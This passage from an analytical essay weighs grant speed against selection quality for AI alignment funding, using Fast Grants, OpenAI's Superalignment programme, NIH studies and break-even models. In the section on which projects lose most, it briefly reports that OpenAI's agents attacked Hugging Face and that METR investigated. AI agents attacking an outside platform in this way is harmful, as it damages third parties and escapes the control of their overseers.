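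A survey of winners cannot measure what was lost to bad picks. A scientist whose project found nothing could truthfully say that it would not have happened without Fast Grants, and would count toward the 64% as much as the Yale team that developed a successful saliva test. The founders acknowledge that many of their grants did not seem to have led to useful discoveries, which they consider normal for any funder and even a sign of healthy risk-taking. They doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions, but they did not report a test of this, such as having a second group of reviewers score the same applications.

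The survey also leaves out the people behind more than 5,700 refused applications. Some may have found other money within weeks, and others may have given up on better projects than the ones Fast Grants chose. The most useful people to ask would have been those who had one enthusiastic reviewer and narrowly missed a grant. If most of them had carried on without much delay, the winners' figure of 64% would look far too high. If most had given up, it would look about right, and the programme's main fault would have been running out of money.

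### What carries over to alignment research

Cowen says that governments and foundations ask him how to copy the model but find their own layers of bureaucracy hard to change. Mills doubts that large institutions can copy it at all. In AI safety, the groups that have copied it are a company's research team, a grant platform and individual donors, all of which could set up a new process without dismantling an old one.

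A short form and a committed budget work in any field, but the rest of the Fast Grants design is harder to transfer. Reviewers could quickly judge whether a COVID-19 project might help within six months. Alignment research has no such test, because much of it concerns AI systems that do not exist yet and researchers disagree about which problems matter most. Many alignment researchers also work alone, so no university has already vetted them or can receive their grants. Reviewers who will give up a week during a pandemic may not do so every month.

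The table compares Fast Grants with two AI safety programmes with short self-imposed deadlines. *Superalignment Fast Grants* describes OpenAI's programme, and *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) announces a round on a new public platform for AI safety funding. "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

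| | Fast Grants, first round | Superalignment Fast Grants | grantmaking.ai round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Heads of academic labs already working on COVID-19 | Academic labs, nonprofits, individuals, graduate students | Anyone with a relevant project, including individuals |
| Size of grant | $10,000 to $500,000 | $100,000 to $2 million | $5,000 to $50,000 |
| Money at launch | Over $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
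| Target for a decision | 48 hours after applying | Four weeks after the deadline | 15 days after the priority deadline |

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI launched its programme in 2023 with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The company's Superalignment team was working on how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, which it thought might arrive within ten years. It wanted to draw new people into the field, so applicants needed no experience of alignment research. Fast Grants, by contrast, had excluded anyone not already doing the kind of work it funded. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research.

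OpenAI used "fast" to describe the review, which it aimed to finish within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline, by 17 March. Someone who applied on 1 January could have waited 76 days for an answer even if OpenAI met its target. Under the Fast Grants rule, the same person would have heard by 3 January.

OpenAI probably had many applications to review. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) gives an acceptance rate below 2%. The University of Virginia reports that one of its computer scientists, Yu Meng, received $200,000. If that was a typical grant, $10 million would have paid for 50 grants, and OpenAI would have had to judge more than 2,500 applications in four weeks.

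It is unclear whether OpenAI met its target, because the public dates are those of the universities' announcements. Virginia's press release, *UVA professor receives OpenAI grant to inform next-generation AI systems* (2024), came out on 18 September, and Oxford announced its award on 13 November, about six and eight months after the promised reply date. But seven months after the application deadline, Meng was only due to start his project "soon", so the decision, the contract or the academic calendar had used up the months that a quick review was meant to save.

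Fortune (2024) reported in mid-May that OpenAI had dissolved the team behind the programme and was folding its work into other research, days after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also left, and all three are listed as contributors to the programme's announcement. The Virginia and Oxford announcements came afterwards, so the awards outlasted the team that designed the programme. Unlike Fast Grants applicants, who relied on a host with an established grants operation, OpenAI's applicants relied on a research group that the company reorganised three months after the deadline.

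OpenAI's later support for outside alignment research has moved more slowly. It committed $7.5 million to Britain's Alignment Project (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). The project's review took five months, partly because shortlisted applicants worked with UK AI Security Institute staff to improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed them, and a four-minute reading leaves no time for that. OpenAI also opened a fellowship for outside safety researchers in 2026, with a closing date of 3 May and decisions due by 25 July, 83 days later (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*). That is nearly three times the four weeks of 2024, but the fellowship does not start until September, so an earlier answer would not have brought the work forward.

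### Regranting through Manifund

Manifund, which compiles the funder digest cited earlier, also runs a regranting programme, which gives individuals budgets to make grants on their own judgement. These regrantors choose projects much as SFF's Speculators do, and Manifund handles the payments. Nobody has to assemble a panel or rank all the applications, and a regrantor who already knows the field has less to read. Manifund treats moving money quickly as a core principle, partly from watching Fast Grants and the FTX Future Fund.

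Manifund can also handle the legal work of funding independent researchers, which Fast Grants avoided by funding only academics. It can act as their fiscal sponsor and repeat the same legal steps for each researcher, as the Mercatus Center did for universities.

A donor can also start quickly by using an existing host. In 2026 the AI researcher Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of making very small grants, and launched his programme the day he sent over his plan. He soon made ten $10,000 grants, mostly for technical AI safety. He asked for unusual, ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support. Fast Grants took a similar attitude by requiring only one or two enthusiastic reviewers.

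The weakness of regranting is that a regrantor can approve a good project within days but may have no duty to answer other applicants. A new applicant could then learn very little from a short median wait among funded projects. Gao's ten grants also total only $100,000. At that average size, a donor would need to make 1,000 grants to give away $10 million, and someone would have to find and check each one.

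### The grantmaking.ai round

The grantmaking.ai round was meant to combine this kind of quick judgement with an open call, which Brooks posted on 29 June 2026. Anyone who applied by 13 July was guaranteed a priority review, and the organisers aimed to make all decisions by 28 July. The longest planned wait was therefore 29 days for someone who applied on the first day and 15 days for someone who applied on 13 July. The organisers intended to decide as they went along, so many answers could come sooner. Later applicants would get a review only if time and money allowed.

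Anton Makiievskyi, a donor, provided the money and assembled the team. The reviewers were three Manifund regrantors: Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; Gavin Leech, who co-founded the research firm Arb Research; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. Applicants did not need a legal entity, because Manifund would pay them. Those who had already written a Manifund proposal could import it with one click, which made the form even quicker to fill in than the one for Fast Grants.

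The organisers set aside $100,000 as regranting budgets for the people who wrote the best comments on other applications. The remaining $900,000 would pay for 18 to 180 grants. They chose small grants because large funders find them hard to evaluate at a reasonable cost. The Long-Term Future Fund used to fill this gap. Rewarding commenters could also produce new grantmakers, whom Muehlhauser considers the field's scarcest resource. Donors can judge outsiders by the careful reviews they write in public.

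The deadlines are targets, and a three-person panel could miss them for the same reason the Long-Term Future Fund did. If 600 people had applied and only one reviewer had read each application, each reviewer would have had 200 to read, the same load as in the first week of Fast Grants. At eight minutes per application, that would take about 27 hours, which is feasible in two weeks alongside a job. If all three had read every application, each would have needed 80 hours, too much to fit into the same two weeks.

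If the first round went well, the organisers hoped to distribute about $1 million a month on a rolling basis, so applicants would not have to wait for a new call. This would be harder to run than a single round, because the reviewers would have to put in those hours every month and the donor would need $12 million a year.

The organisers planned to make most of each application public, along with the reviews. That lets donors find projects the reviewers passed over, but one reader warned that reviewers might be swayed by the first few comments or by well-known names. Fast Grants relied on a single enthusiastic reviewer being able to get a project funded, and a reviewer who can see two low scores may back down. The organisers considered keeping reviewers from seeing each other's scores, but decided against it for this round.

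## When delay harms alignment research

The grantmaking.ai organisers planned to answer priority applicants within 29 days, while applicants to an annual NSF competition wait about 13 months on average for money. A project whose money arrives a year later may lose almost none of its value or all of it.

The argument for faster grants rests on three premises: the work is worth less if it happens later, a lack of money, rather than of people or computing power, is holding up the project, and the applicant can't cover the gap with savings, a salary or another grant. If money is not the obstacle, a faster grant makes no difference. The first and third premises can partly substitute for each other, because a project can lose its value if the subject moves on or if the applicant leaves for other work.

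### How quickly the work loses value

Coefficient Giving is speeding up partly because many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to. Transformative AI would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. It may arrive within a few years, and safety research finished after that would come too late to influence how people build it. But the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking is uncertain about these forecasts and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI is far off.

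One common measure of the pace is METR's 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long people take over it, that a model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot had this length doubling every four months. If it doubles every *D* months, then over a wait of *d* months:

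growth = 2^(*d*/*D*)

Growth is nearly 5-fold over a nine-month wait and about 1.2-fold over a one-month wait. The table also shows a slower doubling time of 196 days, which METR (2026) found for the whole series of models since GPT-2.

| Wait | Example | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Longest planned wait for a decision at grantmaking.ai | 1.2 | 1.1 |
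| 5 months | Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, to payment, if staff met their targets | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 months | NSF's 2023 AI safety competition, average to announcement | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 13 months | Annual NSF competition, average to payment | 9.5 | 4.1 |

The four-month doubling time holds up fairly well as a description of benchmark results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 or 4.4 months, horizons would grow by a factor of 5.7 or 4.1 over nine months. The horizon estimates were less certain, and one possible error would change them by a factor of 2.3, but an error that affects all models equally would not change the growth factor.

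It is less clear that AI is improving as fast at real work as on the benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. However, Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that helps to build better AI). On that estimate, a nine-month wait now spans as much progress as 18 months did before. METR's plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and the estimate covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

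Even if capability does grow fivefold in nine months, research doesn't lose four-fifths of its value. Equal multiples of the time horizon can represent very different gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. More importantly, the time horizon measures what models can do, while the value of a safety result depends on whether it still applies to the models in use when it arrives. A measurement of how often one model deceives its users soon goes out of date, but a reliable way of detecting deception may work on later models too, and would matter more as they became stronger.

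A funder can estimate the harm from a slow grant using the chance that the result will arrive too late to use. Suppose the funder puts that chance at 20% a year, perhaps because transformative AI may arrive or companies may settle on a different design. A nine-month wait then loses 1 − 0.8^0.75, or about 15%, of the project's expected value, while a one-month wait loses about 2%. For a project worth $150,000, the longer wait would lose about $23,000, which is enough to justify some extra staff time.

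Delay would do less harm if AI could soon do the research itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a paper by METR staff, evaluated public models on skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, the models were asked to design new evaluations, and METR employees considered none of these evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been quickest in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for alignment work that comes down to checkable proofs or code, and weak for deciding what to test. Even where AI does take over, its results will come too late for decisions made in the meantime.

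Delay does the most damage when a project is about one particular model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and planned to remove it from ChatGPT about six months later, in October. A researcher who thought of a study on the day of release and applied to an annual NSF competition would have received the money, on average, about seven months after the planned removal. Under Open Philanthropy's 2025 targets, the money would have arrived about one month before it. A rolling fund that paid in 45 days, as EA Funds once aimed to, would have left four and a half months for the study. Researchers might still learn something about method from a study done after the removal, but it would be too late to warn ChatGPT's users about that model.

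### Whether money is the obstacle

Many funders think the field is short of things other than money. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, the founders describe organisations as the scarce resource, and Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If a project cannot find a research engineer until January, it makes no difference whether the grant arrives in October or December.

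The usual reply is that early money helps create the missing organisations and staff. Most people who think of starting something weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job, and EA Funds expects more of them to try if they can count on early money. Coefficient Giving similarly argues that existing groups need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

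How much a quick grant helps depends on whether a group can recruit while it waits. Suppose a new organisation waits five months for a grant and needs four months to recruit. If it can't advertise jobs until it has the money, work starts after nine months, and each month cut from the grant wait lets work start a month sooner. If it can recruit while it waits, work starts after five months, and cutting the grant wait below four months gains nothing. Established groups can often recruit early because they have reserves, but new groups without money can rarely offer anyone a job.

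The Transformative AI Fund's founders also cite Nan Ransohoff, who estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to philanthropic spending. Ransohoff argues that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether the field grows large enough in time to use the money. A single application to a funder with one round a year could take up most of that period. But the founders asked for donations in the same announcement, so they had a reason to stress urgency. If the forecast is right, established groups will soon have less trouble finding money, and speed will matter mainly for first grants.

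Limited computing power is partly a funding problem, because a grant can pay for more. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to plan larger computing budgets. A grant alone cannot secure access to a company's unreleased models, because the company has to agree.

### What a gap in funding does

The best evidence on whether researchers can bridge a funding gap comes from biomedicine. An NIH R01 grant lasts four or five years, after which the head of the lab has to win a renewal, and the new money sometimes starts late. Tham (2023), in *Science, interrupted*, studied these gaps using payment records from 31 universities. Tham counted a renewal as interrupted if it came more than 30 days after the old grant expired, and compared interrupted labs with the rest each month from a year before expiry to a year after. Every lab in the comparison eventually got its renewal, so the study separates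 the effect of a delay from the effect of being refused a renewal.

Among 356 renewals in labs with only one R01, 72 came late. In the worst month, labs with late renewals spent 96% less than the others. Over the 16 months from three months before expiry to 12 months after, they spent 52% less, equivalent to about eight months of normal spending. Pay accounted for most of the fall. The labs were small, with a median of four people on the payroll, and in the month after expiry those with late renewals paid about 87% fewer staff. The comparison somewhat overstates the fall, because labs that knew their renewal was coming could spend up to 90 days ahead of it.

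Labs with several R01s kept their total spending stable through the gap, although they paid about 22% fewer people in the month after a grant expired.

Tham found no detectable effect on publications, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Scientists may have spent the funding gap thinking and writing, or their universities may have provided temporary funding. An administrator told Tham that universities were more willing to provide emergency money for needs such as live animals than for staff, so a lab can stay open through a gap and still lose staff. NIH may also have renewed the strongest projects first, which would exaggerate any harm to publications.

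In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) used tax records to follow lab staff. In labs with one R01, a funding gap of more than 30 days raised the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States by three percentage points, or 40%. For about half of those who stopped working, the change appeared to be permanent.

An alignment researcher who lives on a single grant is in much the same position as these employees, and often has no university to offer teaching work instead. The comparison is weaker for someone applying for a first grant, who has no team to lose yet.

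The disruption of US federal grants since 2025 has provided a larger but messier test. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reports an estimate by Grant Witness that nearly 5,800 NIH grants had been terminated, frozen or disrupted since March 2025. Court orders and settlements helped restore about 4,550 of them, but by then universities had laid off staff and cancelled projects.

Surveys of grantees describe similar damage, though most do not separate late funding from funding that never arrived. According to Healthcare Brew's *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?* (2026), a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the health news site STAT found that 35% had all their money restored after the initial cuts, 26% had some restored and 27% had none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science & Technology Funding Uncertainty Impacts Regular People, Too* reports that 43% of researchers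 had cancelled planned work and 54% had reduced its scope. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* describes a Boston Globe survey in which most of the 367 respondents had delayed hiring and a third had laid off workers. Researchers harmed by funding problems were probably more likely to respond.

Young researchers may be the quickest to leave. In *Before the Exodus?*, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026) surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the changes of early 2025. Barely half thought they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 89% of early-career respondents expected delayed or cancelled funding to affect their future careers, and about 67% reported an effect already. Intentions are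 weaker evidence than tax records, and fear of further cuts probably shaped these answers as much as late payments did.

Economists seem to have coped better. *Science under Threat?* (2026) compared American universities that depend heavily on federal money with those that depend on it less, and found no larger fall in economics research at the more dependent ones. US output did fall relative to Britain's after 2025, but the estimate was imprecise. Economists need fewer staff and less equipment than a biology lab, so they can do more of their work while a grant is late. The same is probably true of theoretical alignment researchers, provided somebody is paying their salaries.

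### Which projects lose most

The three premises fit into one formula. Let *d* be the wait for money and *s* the time the project would need before starting anyway, for example to hire somebody. Let *h* be the half-life of the work, the time in which it loses half its value, and *q* the chance each month that the applicant gives up and does something else. All times are in months. When *d* is longer than *s*:

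share of value lost = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*d* × 2^(−(*d* − *s*)/*h*)

When *d* is shorter than *s*, only the risk of the applicant leaving matters. The values in the table are guesses, chosen to show why the cases differ. A half-life of 36 months implies a yearly risk close to the 20% used above.

| Project | *h* | *s* | *q* | Lost in 9 months | Lost in 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of a new model | 6 | 0 | 0% | 65% | 11% |
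| Independent researcher with a job offer | 60 | 0 | 7% | 53% | 8% |
| New organisation | 36 | 2 | 4% | 39% | 4% |
| Computing credits for a salaried team | 24 | 0 | 0% | 23% | 3% |
| University group with other grants | 36 | 6 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Long theoretical work on a salary | 120 | 0 | 0% | 5% | 1% |

An evaluation of a new model can lose its value before even a fast grant arrives. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in mid-July 2026, and METR published an independent investigation about six weeks later, on 26 August. According to Coefficient Giving, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, helped conduct it. A researcher who had first applied for a grant would have spent most of those six weeks waiting, even if the fund paid within a month. Work like this needs people who already have salaries, so funders have to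 pay them before anyone knows which emergency they will investigate.

In this example, the independent researcher's subject loses little value over time, and almost all of the loss comes from the chance that the researcher leaves. Even if the work never lost value, the loss from a nine-month wait would be 48%. This probably overstates the harm, because someone who takes a PhD place or a job may still do useful alignment research there. A quick answer helps this person more than a quick payment, since a researcher with a firm promise of money can turn down the job.

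A new organisation faces a similar risk with several people at once, because the founders and first employees all have to stay available. Delays to computing grants can also waste salaries. If three researchers cost $45,000 a month and can do only half their work without computing power, each month of delay wastes $22,500 that another funder is already paying. Computing credits are simple to approve for a team that a funder has already checked, so there is little reason to make the team wait for an annual round.

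A university group with several grants can move staff between them, as the labs with several R01s did, and may not be able to take on new students before the next academic year anyway. It would rank much higher in the table if its only grant were about to expire. Theoretical work also ranks higher when the theorist has no salary, because they need income now even if the research will take years.

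### A reliable date or a longer grant

Some researchers would gain more from knowing when the money will come than from getting it sooner. Scientists usually apply to renew an R01 one or two years before it ends, and about 80% of the renewals in Tham's single-grant labs came within 30 days of the old grant's expiry. NIH is slow, but most of these labs avoided a serious gap because they could start early. Tham describes an interruption as both a lack of cash and uncertainty about whether it will come. The study can't separate the two, so some of the damage may come from the uncertainty. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), the head of a Harvard lab said he hadn't talked to his programme officer in years and could only guess at the status of his grant.

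A reliable grant date is little help to someone who has just lost a job or wants to study a model released last week.

Longer grants mean fewer gaps in funding. A researcher on six-month grants who waits one month between them works six months in every seven, or 86% of the time. With two-month waits, this falls to 75%. A researcher who waits six months for a two-year grant works 80% of the time, and has enough time to apply for the next grant before the money runs out. A fund that makes short grants therefore has to be very fast to match a slower fund that makes long ones.

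Professors themselves put a fairly low price on length. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 research-active US professors to imagine a donor offering two grants. One lasted two to five years and its size was given. The other lasted six to ten years, and the professors had to name the size that would make it equally attractive. Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant of *A* dollars over *D* years as proportional to:

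*A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ)

They estimated γ at about 0.77, so professors cared much more about a grant's amount than its length. On average, a professor would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for one more year. The average is lower without the professors most willing to make that trade. By the formula, a professor would accept a cut of about 19% in a grant's size to double its length.

Overall, 36% of the professors chose working faster as one of the two main changes a new grant would bring, but doubling the grant's length reduced that share by about four percentage points. Longer grants made only the tenured professors more willing to take risks. A funder that wants alignment results quickly may therefore not get them by making its grants longer.

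Independent alignment researchers might answer the survey differently. In the model Myers and Tham use, people value longer grants more if they are averse to risk or find it hard to get money elsewhere, and both are likely for someone without a university post. The survey also doesn't measure how much researchers value a quick decision, because the hypothetical donor paid both grants immediately.

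## Whether faster decisions pick worse projects

A funder that decides quickly may choose badly, which could cancel out the benefit of earlier money. It may fund a project it should have refused or refuse one it should have funded. Wasted grants are easier to notice because the funder expects results and doesn't get them, while few funders find out what a refused project would have achieved. A funder can trade one error for the other by raising or lowering its bar, so a longer review is worth the wait only if it tells good projects from bad ones more accurately.

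The extra time can allow for more readers, a meeting where they compare views, checks on the applicant, or improvements to the plan. Some of these cause more delay than others. Five people can read an application as quickly as one, but a panel meeting may be months away.

### What review scores predict

The best data on expert review come from NIH, which gives each application a percentile score, with 0 the best and 100 the worst. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, is an annotated reprint of Li and Agha's 2015 study of 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 to 2008. Li and Agha compared grants that the same review group had judged in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Scores about ten points worse were associated with 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 22% fewer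 papers among the 0.1% most cited, so reviewers were especially good at spotting exceptional work. They were no better than the applicant's record at predicting which projects would produce rarely cited papers.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed only the 102,740 grants in these data with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half had a better score than one from the less cited half about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

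The two results are compatible because citations vary so much. The average grant in Li and Agha's data earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 43 citations, which is easy to see across thousands of grants but almost impossible to see when comparing two. A funder that makes many grants should care about the average. But if a project's value falls by 20% a year, the rate used earlier for alignment research, it loses roughly 15% in eight months, so waiting that long to choose a project with a score ten points better would gain almost nothing.

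That comparison is only a guide, because neither study tested NIH's review against a quicker one. Both also cover only funded grants, so they cannot show how many good projects NIH refused. Li and Agha left out refused applications because funding itself helps people publish, which would have made reviewers look better at choosing projects than they were.

### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers' scores are less useful if equally qualified reviewers would have given different ones. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon tested this in 1981 with 150 NSF proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of the 50 proposals in each field. New reviewers, about four per proposal, scored them again, and their rankings would have reversed a quarter of NSF's decisions. Tossing a coin would have reversed half, so Cole, Cole and Simon concluded that whether a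 proposal was funded depended about half on its merits and its applicant and half on which reviewers it happened to get.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this was exaggerated. The study counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, even if it had moved only a few places. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, and with normally distributed scores a correlation of 0.63 would by itself produce about 28% reversals. The reversal rate therefore adds little information beyond the correlation. NSF's programme officers also read reviewers' comments, which the count ignored, and in economics NSF used panels, which the study did not repeat. Harnad argued that some disagreement is healthy and informative, because experts can have good reasons to see a proposal differently.

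Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewers than on the proposal. But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. *When zero may not be zero* uses the full range of real submissions to NIH and another reviewing body to show that measured agreement will often be zero when researchers compare only the best proposals. Reviewers could agree about every weak application and still disagree about how to rank the strong ones. This pattern fits what Fang and colleagues found.

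Panel discussion brings reviewers on the same panel into agreement, but it does little to make different panels agree. Carnes and Pier (2017) reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, about what chance would produce. An applicant who waits months for a panel to meet may therefore be waiting for a consensus that another panel would not have reached.

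*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Only about 3% of the variation in disagreement came from some reviewers consistently differing from their colleagues more than others did. Most of it was specific to the application or unexplained, so replacing the few reviewers who disagree most would not reduce disagreement much. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did.

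More readers do make an average score more reliable. If *r* is the reliability of one reviewer's score, the reliability of the average of *k* reviewers is:

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

The table uses 0.29 for one reviewer, a value that Hesselberg and colleagues cite from a Norwegian funder. Researchers usually call 0.75 good.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 |
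| 2 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.77 |
| 15 | 0.86 |

The second and third readers improve reliability the most, and they can work at the same time as the first. Fast Grants had at least three readers for every winner, compared with an average of 3.8 at NSF, which would give reliabilities of 0.55 and 0.61. The real gap in reliability was probably wider, because someone who reads for a few minutes is likely to be less consistent than someone who reads for hours. Reliable scores can also be inaccurate, since even fifteen reviewers can share the same mistaken view.

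Some funders report much better agreement among reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* describes a European Union research scheme in which three experts usually judged each proposal, and their scores were very close even before they met. It attributes this partly to the quality of the proposals. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high score will have similar scores, but they may still be unable to tell which proposal is best.

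### Lotteries and AI-assisted review

Fang and colleagues suggested that NIH reviewers could identify only the top 20% of applications, and that NIH could then choose among them at random or according to its own priorities. Several funders already do something similar. New Zealand's Health Research Council began a modified lottery in 2013. The Austrian Science Fund has used one since 2019 in a programme for risky projects, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research*. A board screens anonymous applications, an international jury selects those worth funding, and a lottery is used for the rest.

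In 2025 the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, extended its own trial of a lottery for small research grants. Its Fellows decide which applications meet the quality threshold, and a random draw picks the winners from those. The trial was partly meant to reduce the assessors' work. By January 2025 the winners came from 112 institutions, and more than 40 were independent researchers. An Academy official quoted in *Grantmaking in the AI age* (2026), published by the grants software company SmartyGrants, said that each round drew about 900 applications and funded 27% of them. The official thought the lottery had attracted people who used to rule themselves out.

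These results are about who applies and who wins. It is much harder to find out whether the research is any better or worse. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) used the New Zealand lottery to compare shortlisted researchers who won with those who lost. The comparison is fair because chance separated the two groups, but it included only 88 researchers, followed for an average of 3.8 years. If their output varied as much as it does at NIH, a group that small could reveal only a large effect. The study also measured what money does for good applicants, not whether a panel would have picked better ones. Other recent work relies on opinions, such as *Sceptics and champions* (Davies and Ingram, 2025), which studied what participants thought of a trial that used partial randomisation to share out money for improving research culture.

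A lottery saves reviewers' time, but it may not get applicants an answer much sooner. Someone still has to read every application to apply the threshold, and a draw normally needs a round with a deadline to collect a pool of candidates. A rolling fund could avoid the deadline by drawing separately for each application that passes, with odds set to match its budget. Applicants could then get an answer on the day the reading ended.

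*Randomisation in funding allocation* (Stafford, 2025) describes AFIRE, a programme that helps funders run experiments on their own procedures, including the use of AI to select reviewers. Software that suggests reviewers could remove a delay, since NSF has had trouble finding them in small and fast-moving fields, and people would still judge the proposals.

Some of SFF's Recommenders relied on AI summaries instead of full applications. This saves considerable time, but the reliability formula assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. If six reviewers read the same summary and it leaves out the proposal's best idea, all six will miss it. There seem to be no published results yet on whether evaluators who use these tools choose better or worse projects.

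### What carries over to alignment research

Stephen Cole later argued in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* that low agreement among reviewers reflects how little scientists agree at the frontier of any discipline, rather than a fault in peer review. Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter and what would count as progress, so their reviews of each other's proposals are unlikely to be more consistent than those at NIH. An expert review as long as NIH's would then give a less reliable answer.

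Grant decisions in AI safety are also harder to check afterwards. Citations are a crude measure in biomedicine, and they would be cruder for alignment, where a method meant for future AI systems may go untested for years. SFF scores its Speculation Grants afterwards, but it relies on the opinions of another group of evaluators. No alignment funder has anything like the records of 137,215 grants to use in testing whether a slower process would have chosen better projects.

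The most useful NIH finding here is that experts can distinguish strong proposals from weak ones but struggle to rank the strong ones. An open call for small alignment grants attracts a wide range of applicants, and the Long-Term Future Fund rejected about 70% of its applications in 2022–23. A quick reading may therefore provide much of the benefit of a full review. However, NIH's reviewers did best at identifying exceptional work. If a handful of alignment projects produce most of the benefit, careful reading of the most promising applications is worth more than the averages imply.

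### A break-even calculation

Suppose a funder can choose between a fast process and a slow one that make the same number of grants of the same size. A good project that starts now is worth 1, and a bad project is worth nothing. The fast process gets money to projects *d* months sooner, and the value of a good project falls by a fraction *v* each month. Fast review is better when:

share of good grants under fast review > share under slow review × (1 − *v*)^*d*

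In an invented example, slow review picks a good project 40% of the time, fast review comes eight months sooner, and a delayed project loses 5% of its remaining value each month. A project funded after slow review then keeps 0.95^8, or 66%, of its value, so fast review produces more value if it picks good projects more than about 27% of the time. That threshold depends heavily on how quickly value falls.

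| Fall in value | Value left after 8 months | Fast review must pick well more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 40% |
| 1.8% a month (20% a year) | 86% | 34% |
| 5% a month (46% a year) | 66% | 27% |
| 10% a month (72% a year) | 43% | 17% |

A 5% monthly fall in value suits a study of a particular AI model. For most alignment research, the 20% yearly rate is a better guess, and at that rate fast review has to be nearly as accurate as slow review to be worthwhile. If delay does not reduce a project's value, as with some long theoretical work by salaried researchers, any loss of accuracy counts against fast review.

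The quality of the applications matters too. If a quarter of them are good, a lottery would pick a good one 25% of the time, and a quick reader would need to do only slightly better than chance to pass 27%. If one in twenty is good, the reader would have to do more than five times as well as chance. A fund that starts to attract many weak applicants may have to slow down, or at least screen harder, to keep its success rate from falling.

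The calculation also changes if some bad grants do harm. In every 100 grants, a fast process that picks well 30% of the time funds 30 good projects. The slow process funds 40, but each has shrunk to 66% of its value, so together they are worth about 26.5. The fast process is ahead by about 3.5 good projects. If it also funds four more harmful projects than the slow one, it loses that lead once each of them undoes about nine-tenths of the good that a good project does.

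### Grants that do harm

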